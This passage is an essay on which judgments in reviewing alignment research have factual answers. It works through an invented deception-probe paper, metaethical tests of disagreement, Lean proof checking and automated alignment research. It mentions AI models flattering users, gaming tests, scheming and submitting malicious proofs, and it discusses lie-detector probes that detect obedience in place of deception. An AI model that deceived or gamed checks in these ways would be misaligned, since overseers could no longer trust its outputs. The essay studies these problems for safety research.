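# Which parts of alignment research evaluation have a fact of the matter

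## What an assessment of alignment research says

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and how to tell whether a system does. It includes mathematical proofs, experiments on existing language models, and arguments about systems not yet built. Reviewers judge this work to advise conferences and journals on what to publish, and funders judge it to decide which projects to pay for. Recently, researchers have also begun to rate alignment work so that others can use the ratings to test or train AI models, in the hope that models will do more of the research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. They used the scores to build 92 pairs of proposals, each with a clear favorite, and counted how often a model picked the same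 favorite. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and they estimate that a human researcher would do so 77% of the time.

A single score can combine several judgments. A reviewer who gives a paper four out of five may think that the proof is correct, the experiment is sound, the topic matters and more people should work on it. If two reviewers disagree about whether the proof is correct, one of them is wrong, but it is much less clear that either must be wrong if they disagree about how much the topic matters.

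### An invented paper and six statements about it

An invented paper will serve as the example. Its authors build a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). They say that their probe detects when the model knowingly gives a false answer. They offer two results. One is a theorem that puts an upper bound on the probe's error rate, given some assumptions about the activations. The other is an experiment in which the probe correctly sorts 94% of the answers in a test set into honest and knowingly false. A favorable review of the paper might come down to six statements:

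1. The theorem follows from its assumptions.
2. The 94% is real, and leaked labels did not cause it.
3. What the probe detects is deception.
4. The probe would work on much more capable models.
5. The result is important.
6. The direction deserves more funding.

Labels "leak" when something in the test data gives away the right answer, so a classifier can score well without detecting what it is supposed to detect.

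A reviewer can accept one of these statements and reject the next. The theorem may follow from assumptions that no real model satisfies. The probe may be accurate but detect something other than deception, as some real probes do. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. The false answers could therefore be identified from the system prompt alone, the standing instruction that sets the model's role. Several earlier probes had learned from data with the same flaw. To remove it, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested then failed.

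They also looked for what the probes had learned instead. In one test, the model gets a sum, 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer is written "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer is written "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to recognize obedience will mark the wrong answer as the honest one. Two other tests checked whether the probes had learned to track how likely the model was to produce an answer, or what the character it was playing believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A reviewer of the invented paper who has confirmed statement 2 therefore still has to check statement 3.

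Some of that work is on the word "deception". Von Klinski and colleagues cite a common definition, that an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. This is hard to apply to a model playing a flat-earther, because one has to say whose beliefs count. They chose the default assistant's beliefs, because a user reads the same falsehood whatever happened inside the model. If the character's beliefs counted instead, the same sentence would not be a lie. So statement 3 has a definite answer only after the reviewer has defined deception.

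### Having an answer and being able to check it

A judgment is truth-apt if it can be true or false, rather than only expressing a preference or an attitude. False judgments are also truth-apt, so "The 94% is real" counts even if widespread label leakage in the test set makes it false.

Philosophers have long disputed whether judgments that something is good, important or worth doing can be true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, cognitivists hold that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false, while non-cognitivists hold that they express something closer to approval or desire. Emotivists, who are one kind of non-cognitivist, compare calling a person virtuous to cheering for them. Most non-cognitivists today extend the view to evaluative language in general, which includes statement 5. On the emotivist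 reading, a reviewer who calls the probe result important is applauding it. A subjectivist, who is a kind of cognitivist, thinks she is reporting her own approval, which is a true or false claim about her. A realist, also a cognitivist, thinks the result either is or isn't important, and that she may be mistaken. Philosophers have not settled whether the purely evaluative parts of statements 5 and 6 can be true or false. Both statements also depend on ordinary facts, which reviewers can get wrong.

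There is a fact of the matter about a question if some answer to it is correct, whether or not anyone can find out which. A judgment is verifiable if people can in practice check whether it is true. In *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936), the philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the example of whether there are mountains on the far side of the moon. Nobody could check at the time, because no rocket could yet take anyone there to look. Spacecraft have since photographed mountains there that already existed in 1936, so the question had a correct answer before anyone could verify it.

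Statement 4 is in much the same position. The much more capable models do not exist yet, so nobody can run the probe on them. Once they do, the most informative test may be too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not show what happens in a body, while giving it to a patient is direct, but if the drug fails the patient is already dead. The direct test for alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent system that might be misaligned, and nobody could correct the method after a catastrophe. For the probe, that would mean letting a very capable model lie where a lie does serious damage, and waiting to see whether the probe catches it.

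Researchers can test on weaker models and on stand-ins. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists honesty evaluations, probes and experiments on "model organisms" (models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait) as examples of such proxies. Somebody then has to judge how much the proxy results reveal about the system that matters. Testing a lie detector is harder still, because even with access to the powerful model, researchers would need to know independently which of its answers were lies. Baig and colleagues single out attributing beliefs and intentions to models as difficult.

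None of this bears on whether statement 4 is true. It does need sharpening before it has one answer: which models, with the probe retrained or not, and what error rate counts as working. Suppose two reviewers settle on the first model that outperforms human experts at most research tasks, a probe retrained by the paper's recipe, and at least 90% of answers sorted correctly. One of them now predicts success and the other predicts failure. If a lab builds the model, one of them is right, and that reviewer is right today, years before anybody could show it. (If no lab ever builds it, the dispute becomes one about what would have happened, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions always have answers.)

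### Sorting research by how well people can check it

Much recent writing on evaluating alignment research is about checking it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of domain "according to how work in these domains gets evaluated".

"Number-go-up" domains have a clear metric, and the main question is whether it improved. The standard example is a model's error in predicting internet text. Alignment has some metrics like this, such as how often a model flatters its user or games its tests. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten such failures, though the company cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

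"Normal science" covers questions like whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether an experiment was any good. It also includes mathematics, which has strong methods of checking. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record in these fields because they have constant contact with experiment and can use formal methods.

In "conceptual research", neither experiment nor mathematics helps much. People argue their way to a view and do not find out afterwards whether they were right. His examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, where he finds the record of human evaluation much weaker. Work is conceptual in this sense when the tools to check it are lacking, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it does not count because experiment and mathematics could test it.

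Bowkis and colleagues use a simpler scale, taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out the implications of a research paper, lack clear criteria, and "reasonable experts may disagree" about them. They divide the fuzzy tasks further. People are good at some, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot explain how they do it. Human judgment is "systematically flawed" on others, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise.

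Neither scheme was made for sentences in a review, but the six statements fit into both without much forcing.

| Statement | Domain in Carlsmith's scheme | Crisp or fuzzy | Truth-apt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Theorem follows | Normal science (formal methods) | Crisp | Yes |
| 2. The 94% is real | Normal science | Mostly crisp | Yes |
| 3. It detects deception | Normal science, partly conceptual | Fuzzy | Yes, given a definition |
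| 4. Works on more capable models | Conceptual (futurism) | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Yes, once sharpened |
| 5. Important | Conceptual | Fuzzy | Disputed |
| 6. Deserves more funding | Conceptual | Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Disputed |

The last column can't be inferred from the two before it. Statements 4 and 6 have the same entries on both scales, but one is a forecast and the other is at least partly a judgment about what is worth doing. Carlsmith notes that questions in futurism often have a true empirical answer that people can't get when they need to evaluate the work. That is a reason to separate futurism from political debate when asking which questions have an answer, but not when asking, as he does, where human evaluators are likely to struggle.

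The boundary around statement 1 also needs care. A computer can check a proof line by line, but the theorem is about a mathematical stand-in for a dishonest answer. Formal methods cannot check whether the stand-in captures what people mean by dishonesty. Carlsmith makes this point about formalizations in general and counts that part of the work as conceptual. A reviewer who writes "the theory is right" may have certified the proof without considering the stand-in.

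A short post on testing AI agents, *benchmarking real work* (2026), comes closest to separating two meanings of "fuzzy". A task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear, or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. Once sharpened, statement 4 is fuzzy only in the second sense, while statements 5 and 6 are fuzzy in both. A task with an unclear goal can still have a right answer, since the person who set it may be able to say what she wanted. But if two funders want different things, there may be no right answer.

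A judgment can be "systematically flawed" only if there is a right answer for it to miss. The main historical example in Bowkis and colleagues clearly meets that condition. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They were wrong the whole time, but gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

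It is less obvious that the condition holds for steering a body of research, which the same paper also lists as hard to supervise. Steering includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing, which is very close to statement 6. Bowkis and colleagues do have a defense, because they fix the aim in advance. The research program they describe is supposed to produce a well-calibrated estimate of the risk that the next AI system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and the estimate should show that the risk is low. Some ways of dividing the money would serve that aim better than others, and people can be badly wrong about which. A funder who cares more about the harms of present-day systems has a different aim. The history of the aether doesn't show that her aim is wrong, so calling her choice flawed would require a separate argument against that aim.

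*TASTE* treats human judgment as the ground truth because nothing better is available for tasks this hard to verify, and it acknowledges that disagreement among the raters makes it unclear what the ground truth should be. If one proposal in each pair really is better, the raters' 77% agreement means that researchers make a fair number of mistakes, and even full agreement would not rule out a mistake they all share. If some pairs have no better proposal, part of the disagreement is faultless, meaning that neither side is mistaken, and a model that picks the less popular proposal in such a pair is not wrong. The 77% figure does not show which of these is the case.

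## How to tell a factual dispute from a difference in values

When raters pick different proposals, at least one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling these cases apart. They developed the tests using disputes about wages, paintings and stewed rhubarb, but the tests also apply to research reviews.

Suppose two people review the invented paper. Ruth accepts statement 5, that the result is important, and Peter rejects it. They differ in three ways. Ruth expects AI companies to use probes like this one within a few years, and Peter does not. By "important", Ruth means that a result would do a lot of good if it worked as hoped, while Peter means that it changes what other researchers do. Ruth cares most about preventing a catastrophe that future AI systems might cause, while Peter cares most about the people whom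 present systems harm.

### Beliefs and attitudes

Stevenson's *Facts and Values* (1963) distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when they believe incompatible things and neither is content to leave the other's belief unchallenged, as when doctors argue about what caused an illness. People disagree in attitude when one favors something the other opposes or favors less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged, as when two men going out to dinner together want different restaurants.

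An argument about attitudes can still be a disagreement in belief. If one person thinks most voters will support a new tax and another thinks they won't, the two disagree about a fact, whether or not either of them likes the tax. Ruth and Peter could likewise argue about whether most alignment researchers would call the result important. A survey would settle that question, but not whether Ruth and Peter should call it important themselves.

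Stevenson thought that arguments about value usually involve both kinds of disagreement. In one of his examples, a union says that a company ought to pay its workers more, and the company says it ought not. They may hold different beliefs about how much the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. But their attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant to the argument. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call that irrelevant, even if it is true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. The argument also ends when their attitudes agree. Once the company comes to favor the raise, the union stops pressing its point about the cost of living, even if they still disagree about it.

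Ruth can ask Peter whether he would change his rating if he came to share her view of the facts. If he would call the result important once he expected companies to use the probe, their disagreement comes from a difference in belief. If he would not, they should look for another belief on which they differ, though they may not find one. Stevenson held that two people could share all their beliefs, make no error of logic, overlook no evidence, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social status. He declined to guess how often this happens. He thought nobody had good grounds for believing that shared beliefs will bring shared attitudes, but he considered the assumption useful because people who make it keep looking for the beliefs on which they differ.

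### Banning the contested word

Ruth and Peter also mean different things by "important", and some disputes are only about what a word means. Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being first in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. Everyone agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

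To detect verbal disputes, Chalmers suggests that people stop using the contested word and its undisputed synonyms, and see whether they can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. When they have rival definitions, they can also number them. Ruth's "important₁" means that the result would do a lot of good if it worked as hoped, and Peter's "important₂" means that it changes what other researchers do. If Peter grants that the result is important₁, and Ruth grants that it is not important₂, that part of their dispute was about a word. They could do the same with "alignment", which researchers also use in several senses.

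Ruth and Peter can still disagree about the forecast about AI companies without using the word "important", so their dispute is only partly verbal. They also still disagree about how reviewers ought to weigh harms. Ruth thinks reviewers ought to give more weight to a possible future catastrophe than to present harms, and Peter thinks they ought not. If they also banned "ought", "should", "better" and similar words, they would have no way to state this second disagreement.

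Chalmers considers a Kantian and a consequentialist who agree on all the nonmoral properties of an act but disagree about whether it is right. They can't state their disagreement without moral words, but Chalmers still thinks it is substantive. He calls it a bedrock dispute, meaning that nobody can put it in more basic terms. So when two people can't restate a dispute without the contested words, it may be either verbal or bedrock, and one has to judge which. He thinks bedrock disputes are rare. If two people agree on everything else about an object and still argue about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word.

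### Disagreeing without a mistake

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings and have thought about them enough, and each might be wrong to change her mind. Kölbel does not say that every disagreement about taste is faultless. A man who has forgotten what an actress looked like may be mistaken about how pretty she was, and a photograph may correct him.

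He thinks most people believe that faultless disagreements exist, and yet there is a short argument that they don't. Applied to Ruth and Peter, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the result is important. Then Peter believes something untrue.
2. Suppose it is not important. Then Ruth believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

The argument doesn't depend on what the claim is about, so it works equally well for food. In *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, Wright (2006) imagines that he finds stewed rhubarb disagreeable and another philosopher, Timothy Williamson, finds it delicious. People would ordinarily say that the two contradict each other, that neither need be mistaken, and that each may reasonably keep his opinion. The argument seems to show that these three things cannot all be true.

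Wright responds by rejecting a step of logic. He accepts that it can't be true that neither man is mistaken, but he doesn't conclude that one of them is, because that inference assumes that rhubarb must be either delicious or not. Wright thinks truths about taste must be knowable, and he sees no guarantee that every question of taste has a knowable answer. Kölbel finds this too weak, because if someone insists that one of the two men is wrong, Wright cannot deny it and can only stay silent. Kölbel instead rejects the third step, in favor of a relativism described below.

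Kölbel's definition is hard to use as a test because Ruth and Peter would already have to know whether either of them is mistaken, which is what they wanted to find out. Wright had earlier proposed an easier test in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A subject exerts what he called cognitive command if one can know in advance that any difference of opinion about it involves a cognitive shortcoming, such as poor information or bad reasoning. He made exceptions for disagreements that come from vague words or from people requiring different amounts of evidence.

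Statement 2, that the 94% is real, passes this test. If Ruth thinks that labels leaked and Peter thinks they did not, we know that one of them has not seen all the data, has misread the code or has drawn a bad inference, even before we find out which. Statement 5 fails the test. "Important" is vague, so a dispute about a borderline result does not show whether the statement is factual. But even if the result is clearly important by Ruth's priorities and clearly unimportant by Peter's, we cannot know in advance that one of them has missed some evidence or reasoned badly.

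A realist about importance might object that anyone who weighs the two harms wrongly has reasoned badly about what matters. The test does not rule this out. Kölbel notes that critics have repeatedly complained that the test requires an independent account of what counts as cognitive. The lack of such an account is most serious in disputes about value.

### Better and worse judges

Even if importance is partly a matter of taste, some people may have better taste than others. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, held that beauty belongs to the viewer's feelings and is not a quality of the object. But he thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as claiming that a molehill was as high as a mountain. In his view, a good critic has sound sense, notices fine details, has practiced on many works and compared them, and is free of prejudice. Hume took the joint verdict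 of such critics as the standard of taste, and he insisted that it is a question of fact whether a particular person is one of them.

Hume illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other that it is good apart from a slight taste of iron, and the others laugh at them both. When the barrel is emptied, an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Hume adds that the two men would have had the finer palates even if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would have been harder to convince the others. The key shows that the men could detect iron and leather, but not that wine is worse for tasting of them. Hume based that second judgment on what has pleased people in many countries and ages.

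Reviewers can check most of Hume's marks of a good judge without first deciding whether the probe result is important. Suppose Peter has read one paper about lie-detecting probes, while Ruth has reviewed thirty but owns shares in a company that makes them. He lacks practice and comparison, and she may be prejudiced. Either fact is a reason to give that reviewer's rating less weight. Wright doubts that anybody really believes in well-qualified judges of basic tastes, and he seems right about rhubarb. Hume's idea is more plausible for research, because judging research takes knowledge that some people have and others lack.

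Hume acknowledged that his standard cannot settle every disagreement, because good critics still differ in temperament and in the customs of their age and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can decide between these preferences. It is less clear that Hume would have been as tolerant of the disagreement between Ruth and Peter. He thought a poem had a real flaw if it presented vicious conduct without condemning it, whatever the customs of the time. If Peter thinks Ruth is callous toward people who are suffering now, he will not accept that their disagreement is only like one between readers who prefer Ovid and readers who prefer Tacitus.

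### Where the tests give different results

Suppose Ruth and Peter now agree about what AI companies will do and have stopped arguing about the word. They still have different priorities, and the tests do not classify this difference the same way.

If one reviewer calls a result important and another says it isn't, Stevenson's test counts this as a disagreement in attitude only if they mind the difference. If each files a review and is content for the other to think differently, they do not disagree in his sense. On Kölbel's definition they still disagree, as long as one believes that the result is important and the other believes that it isn't. If they then join a panel that has one grant to award, they have to make a joint choice, like the two men choosing a restaurant in Stevenson's example, and he would count them as disagreeing too.

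Chalmers's test classifies the difference as substantive because it is not about words. The difference may still be one of values rather than fact, since a clash of attitudes also survives when people change their vocabulary. The test separates disputes about words from all others, but it does little to show whether one of the others concerns a fact or a value.

Cognitive command and Kölbel's definition give different results if Ruth and Peter have the same evidence and both reason well, but one of them still believes something false. Their disagreement involves no cognitive shortcoming, but it isn't faultless in Kölbel's sense, since a false belief is a mistake. Kölbel uses the name "mitigated realism" for the view that such cases are possible, and he finds it puzzling. He asks how a thinker who applied the right method correctly could arrive at a falsehood, and argues that if her evidence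 was not good enough, she should have withheld judgment. His objection is strongest for taste, where it is hard to see what could make an opinion false other than the reactions of people who have tasted carefully. It is much weaker for questions about the world, because good evidence sometimes misleads careful people.

Hume's test can reveal a fault in an attitude, which Stevenson's test is not designed to do. Finding that Ruth and Peter differ in attitude does not show that their attitudes are equally good, because one of them may have formed an attitude from prejudice or a careless reading.

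### What realists, relativists and expressivists would say

None of these tests settles whether there is a fact of the matter about the priorities Ruth and Peter still disagree on. That depends on what kind of judgment people make when they call research important, and philosophers have given several answers.

A realist thinks that if two people disagree about whether a result is important, one of them is wrong, whatever reviewers feel about the result. This fits the way people argue, since each tries to show that the other has missed something. Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, calls the most extreme form of this view rampant realism. It holds that one party is wrong even if nobody could ever find out which. This seems to Wright close to superstition when two men disagree about whether rhubarb is delicious. Neither man has any reason to think that his palate detects the real facts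 about deliciousness, so it is hard to see why he should trust it. A more moderate realist can follow Hume and say that the important results are those that qualified judges would find important.

One of the two kinds of relativist, the indexical relativist, thinks that the sentence "The result is important" contains a hidden reference to the speaker. Ruth means that the result is important by her standards, Peter means that it is not important by his, and both are right. One objection is that Ruth and Peter then do not contradict each other. Wright compares them to two companions deciding whether to visit one more museum, one of whom says "I am tired" while the other replies "Well, I am not." Kölbel adds an objection about changing one's mind. If Ruth thinks on Monday that the result is important and decides by Wednesday that it isn't, she will say that her Monday opinion was false, even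 though her standards did favor the result on Monday. An indexical relativist has to say that her Monday opinion was true too, because it was about the standards she had then.

Kölbel's own relativism avoids this. On his view, Ruth and Peter judge the same claim, which is true from one perspective and false from another, much as "it is raining" may be true at noon and false at three. A person makes a mistake by believing something that is untrue from their own perspective, and perhaps neither Ruth nor Peter has done that. He thinks perspectives differ only on some subjects. Anyone who learns to count chairs learns that two people who disagree about how many there are can't both be right, but a child who learns the word "delicious" also learns that others may disagree about what is delicious. If importance is like deliciousness, then judgments about it can be true or false, but there is no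 single correct answer for Ruth and Peter to find.

Expressivists are non-cognitivists, so they take a sentence such as "the result is important" to express an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* identifies emotivism, which Stevenson helped develop, as a precursor of the expressivism of Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard. The best-known difficulty for expressivism concerns longer sentences. A person who says "if the result is important, the journal should publish it" has not praised the result, so it is hard to explain what "important" contributes to the sentence if the word is used to express praise.

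### From "evaluative" to "no fact of the matter"

The claim that importance is a value judgment does not by itself show that there is no fact of the matter about it. People sometimes argue that it does, but their argument needs the further premise that no value judgment has a fact of the matter. Realists reject this premise, so the argument can persuade only people who already accept it. The premise is easy to overlook. *Four Types of Disagreement*, a forum post that sorts disputes into facts, values, strategy and labels, describes disputes about values as fundamentally about subjective preferences, but acknowledges in a footnote that moral realists might count pretty much all of them as disputes about facts.

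An expressivist can reply that she has argued for the premise. Stevenson observed that anyone who recognizes something as good becomes more inclined to favor it, whereas a person can learn that most people approve of it and remain unmoved. He also adopted G. E. Moore's point that however many scientific facts people know about a thing, they can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore concluded that goodness is a non-natural property. Stevenson thought attitudes explained the same observations without such properties, which he called "the invisible shadows cast by emotive meaning". Realists have offered answers to these arguments. For example, a depressed person may see that a thing is good and feel no pull toward it, so perhaps recognizing value and being moved by it are separate.

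Some expressivists also resist the conclusion. Blackburn, who calls his position quasi-realism, agrees that value judgments express attitudes, but tries to show that people who start from attitudes can still be entitled to talk as realists do. Saying "it is true that the result is important" adds nothing to saying that the result is important, so a reviewer who calls the result important can also call that judgment true. She can even say that the result would still be important if no reviewer thought so. On Blackburn's view, she is then expressing another attitude, a refusal to let importance depend on what reviewers think.

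Kölbel points out that a quasi-realist expressivist accepts ordinary logic, and surely accepts that it is a mistake to judge a result important if it isn't. These two commitments are enough to rebuild the argument against faultless disagreement without using the word "true". The quasi-realist must therefore agree that Ruth or Peter is mistaken, and can say as readily as a realist that their question has a correct answer. The quasi-realist and the realist still disagree about what Ruth is doing when she judges the result important. Wright worries that an expressivist who keeps this much of ordinary talk, but denies that it concerns real truths or beliefs, is only using "truth" and "belief" in an unusually demanding sense.

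### Two bad inferences

Long disputes often concern facts, so years of argument about whether a kind of research matters don't show that there is nothing to be right about. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) gives the example of the stars, which look the same size all year. Astronomers who put the Earth at the center took this to confirm their view, since the stars would then always be equally far away. Those who put the sun at the center replied that the stars are so distant that the Earth's movement makes no visible difference. The observation supported both views and kept the dispute going, although the Earth was moving around the sun the whole time. Other disputes may never end because the evidence is gone. Wright mentions the question of whether infant mortality was significantly higher in Victorian times than in Roman times. Historians may never have good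 enough Roman figures to settle it, but a definite number of Roman infants died.

A more careful version of the inference starts from disagreements that would persist even if everyone had all the relevant information and made no mistakes. Cohnitz and Marques, in *Disagreements*, describe philosophers who conclude from faultless disagreement about a subject that it contains no objective truths. Whether this follows depends on what "faultless" means. If it means that neither side believes anything false, no single answer is correct for everybody, and the conclusion follows almost at once. But nobody can establish that neither side is wrong just by watching them disagree. If "faultless" means only that both sides reasoned well from the same evidence, one of them may still be wrong. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the sort of faultless disagreement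 people have about taste is compatible with a realist account of what their words mean. Davis (2010), in *An Alternative to Relativism*, similarly argues that some moral disagreements might survive full information without requiring people who think moral judgments can be true or false to become relativists.

Agreement does not show that a question is factual, either. If all five members of a panel find stewed rhubarb delicious, whether it is delicious is still a matter of taste. People can also come to agree for reasons unrelated to the facts. Stevenson observed that when one person calls something good, this influences a second person to approve of it, who then influences a third. He thought this was largely why moral attitudes are more alike within a community than between distant ones. Researchers who trained in the same few groups could come to share priorities in the same way, whether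 or not the priorities are correct.

Sometimes people only seem to agree, because they use the same word to mean different things. Hume noticed that all critics praise elegance and simplicity in writing, but discover when they discuss particular works that they meant different things by those words. Chalmers calls this merely verbal agreement. If other laboratories had begun to copy the probe, Peter would have called the result important too. He and Ruth would then have given the paper the same score, and the editor would have had no reason to suspect that they meant different things by "important".

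## Correctness of proofs, experiments and arguments

A reviewer who calls a paper correct may mean that the proof is valid, that the experiment supports the stated conclusion, or that the arguments are good. Two reviewers could agree on all three and still disagree about whether the result is important. People check proofs, experiments and arguments in different ways, and none of these checks is complete.

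### What a proof checker certifies

Suppose the theorem in the invented paper assumes that the activations form two round, bell-shaped clouds of the same width, one for honest answers and one for knowingly false ones. Let Δ be the distance between their centers in standard deviations. A probe that draws its dividing line halfway between the centers misclassifies a share Φ(−Δ/2) of the answers, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This share is 6% when Δ = 3.1, so the theorem is that the error rate is at most 6% if the centers are at least 3.1 standard deviations apart.

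Authors could have a computer check their proof. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the file contains or imports. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that a theorem can pass the everyday check and still depend on an unproved step. Authors may write "sorry" where a step is missing, and Lean then treats that step as an axiom. A later theorem that relies on it still gets the blue check marks that signal a finished proof, but a command that lists the theorem's axioms reveals the missing step.

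The Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. Someone trustworthy first writes down the theorem without a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, including every definition it uses, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels. An invalid proof could still get through if Lean's logic were unsound, if the tool had a fault, or if all the kernels shared a bug.

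Even a proof checked by software may not prove the theorem people wanted. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, and wrote out the full result in Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, publishing a checked proof to claim a theorem before they write an explanation for people. One reader asked how much confidence the Lean proof alone should give. Another replied that bugs in Lean seem to surface only in examples built to provoke them, and that a mistake in translating the problem into Lean is a more likely cause of failure.

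A Lean translation of the probe theorem could get a single definition wrong. Suppose "error rate" in the paper means the share of lies that the probe misses, but the Lean version defines it as the share of all answers that the probe misclassifies. If 1% of answers are lies, a probe that calls every answer honest has an error rate of 100% by the paper's definition and 1% by the Lean version's. Lean will accept a valid proof about either. It will also accept a proof that the error rate is zero if the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Whether the Lean version matches the paper is still a factual question, as long as the paper is precise enough to have one meaning.

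At least one theorem from alignment theory has a Lean proof. It concerns debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a judge who could not work out the answer alone. Early theory assumed that the honest debater could simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, which is impractical. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

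Their main result on randomized computations assumes that the computation can consult an oracle, an outside source (such as a person) that answers questions with certain probabilities. The computation must also be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if none of the oracle's answer probabilities changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε. If K is 2, changing the oracle's probabilities by one percentage point changes the final probability by at most two points, but if K is 100, the same change could turn a certain yes into a certain no.

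*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a DeepMind project, proves in Lean that the debate protocol gives the right result. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem fairly simple. Unlike the paper's theorem, the Lean version leaves out how much memory the computation needs and counts only oracle queries as time. It also defines the Lipschitz condition slightly differently, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

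Lean cannot show that a real safety question satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The case for deploying a model might depend so heavily on one human judgment that a slightly different answer would reverse the conclusion. The proof also does not show that training will produce a debater that follows the honest strategy. Both are questions about people and AI systems, and researchers would have to investigate them by experiment.

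The probe theorem has the same limitation. Real activations are never exactly normally distributed, so the theorem's assumptions are strictly false. Researchers can measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution and compare the error rate the theorem predicts with the observed one. How close a match a reviewer should demand depends partly on how much harm a missed lie would do.

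### Four questions about an experiment

Calling an experiment correct can mean four different things. For the probe, they are as follows.

| Notion | Question about the probe | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Would the same experiment give 94% again? | Running it again, including with other random seeds |
| Internal validity | Did the probe earn the 94%, or did leaked labels or repeated tries at the test set produce it? | Removing the suspected cause and testing on fresh data |
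| Construct validity | Is the thing it detects deception? | A definition of deception, and cases where deception and its usual companions come apart |
| External validity | Would it work on other models and in other situations? | Trying it there |

Statement 2, that the 94% is real, covers the first two rows. Statement 3 is about construct validity and statement 4 is about external validity. Each row has a fact of the matter once people agree on the details, such as how close to 94% a second run must come. An experiment can pass one test and fail the next. For example, if labels leaked, everyone who reruns the code on the same data will still get 94%.

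### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from April 2026, shows how much the four can differ. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI systems that are smarter than the people who will have to supervise them.

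In the main dataset, each example is a pair of chatbot replies, and the model has to say which is better. The weak teacher, a small version of the Qwen model, makes mistakes, and the strong student, a larger version, should end up more accurate than its teacher. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy when it learns only from the weak teacher, and C is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on the correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

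Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague research direction and worked in its own sandbox. The agents shared findings and code and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They had no direct access to the correct labels.

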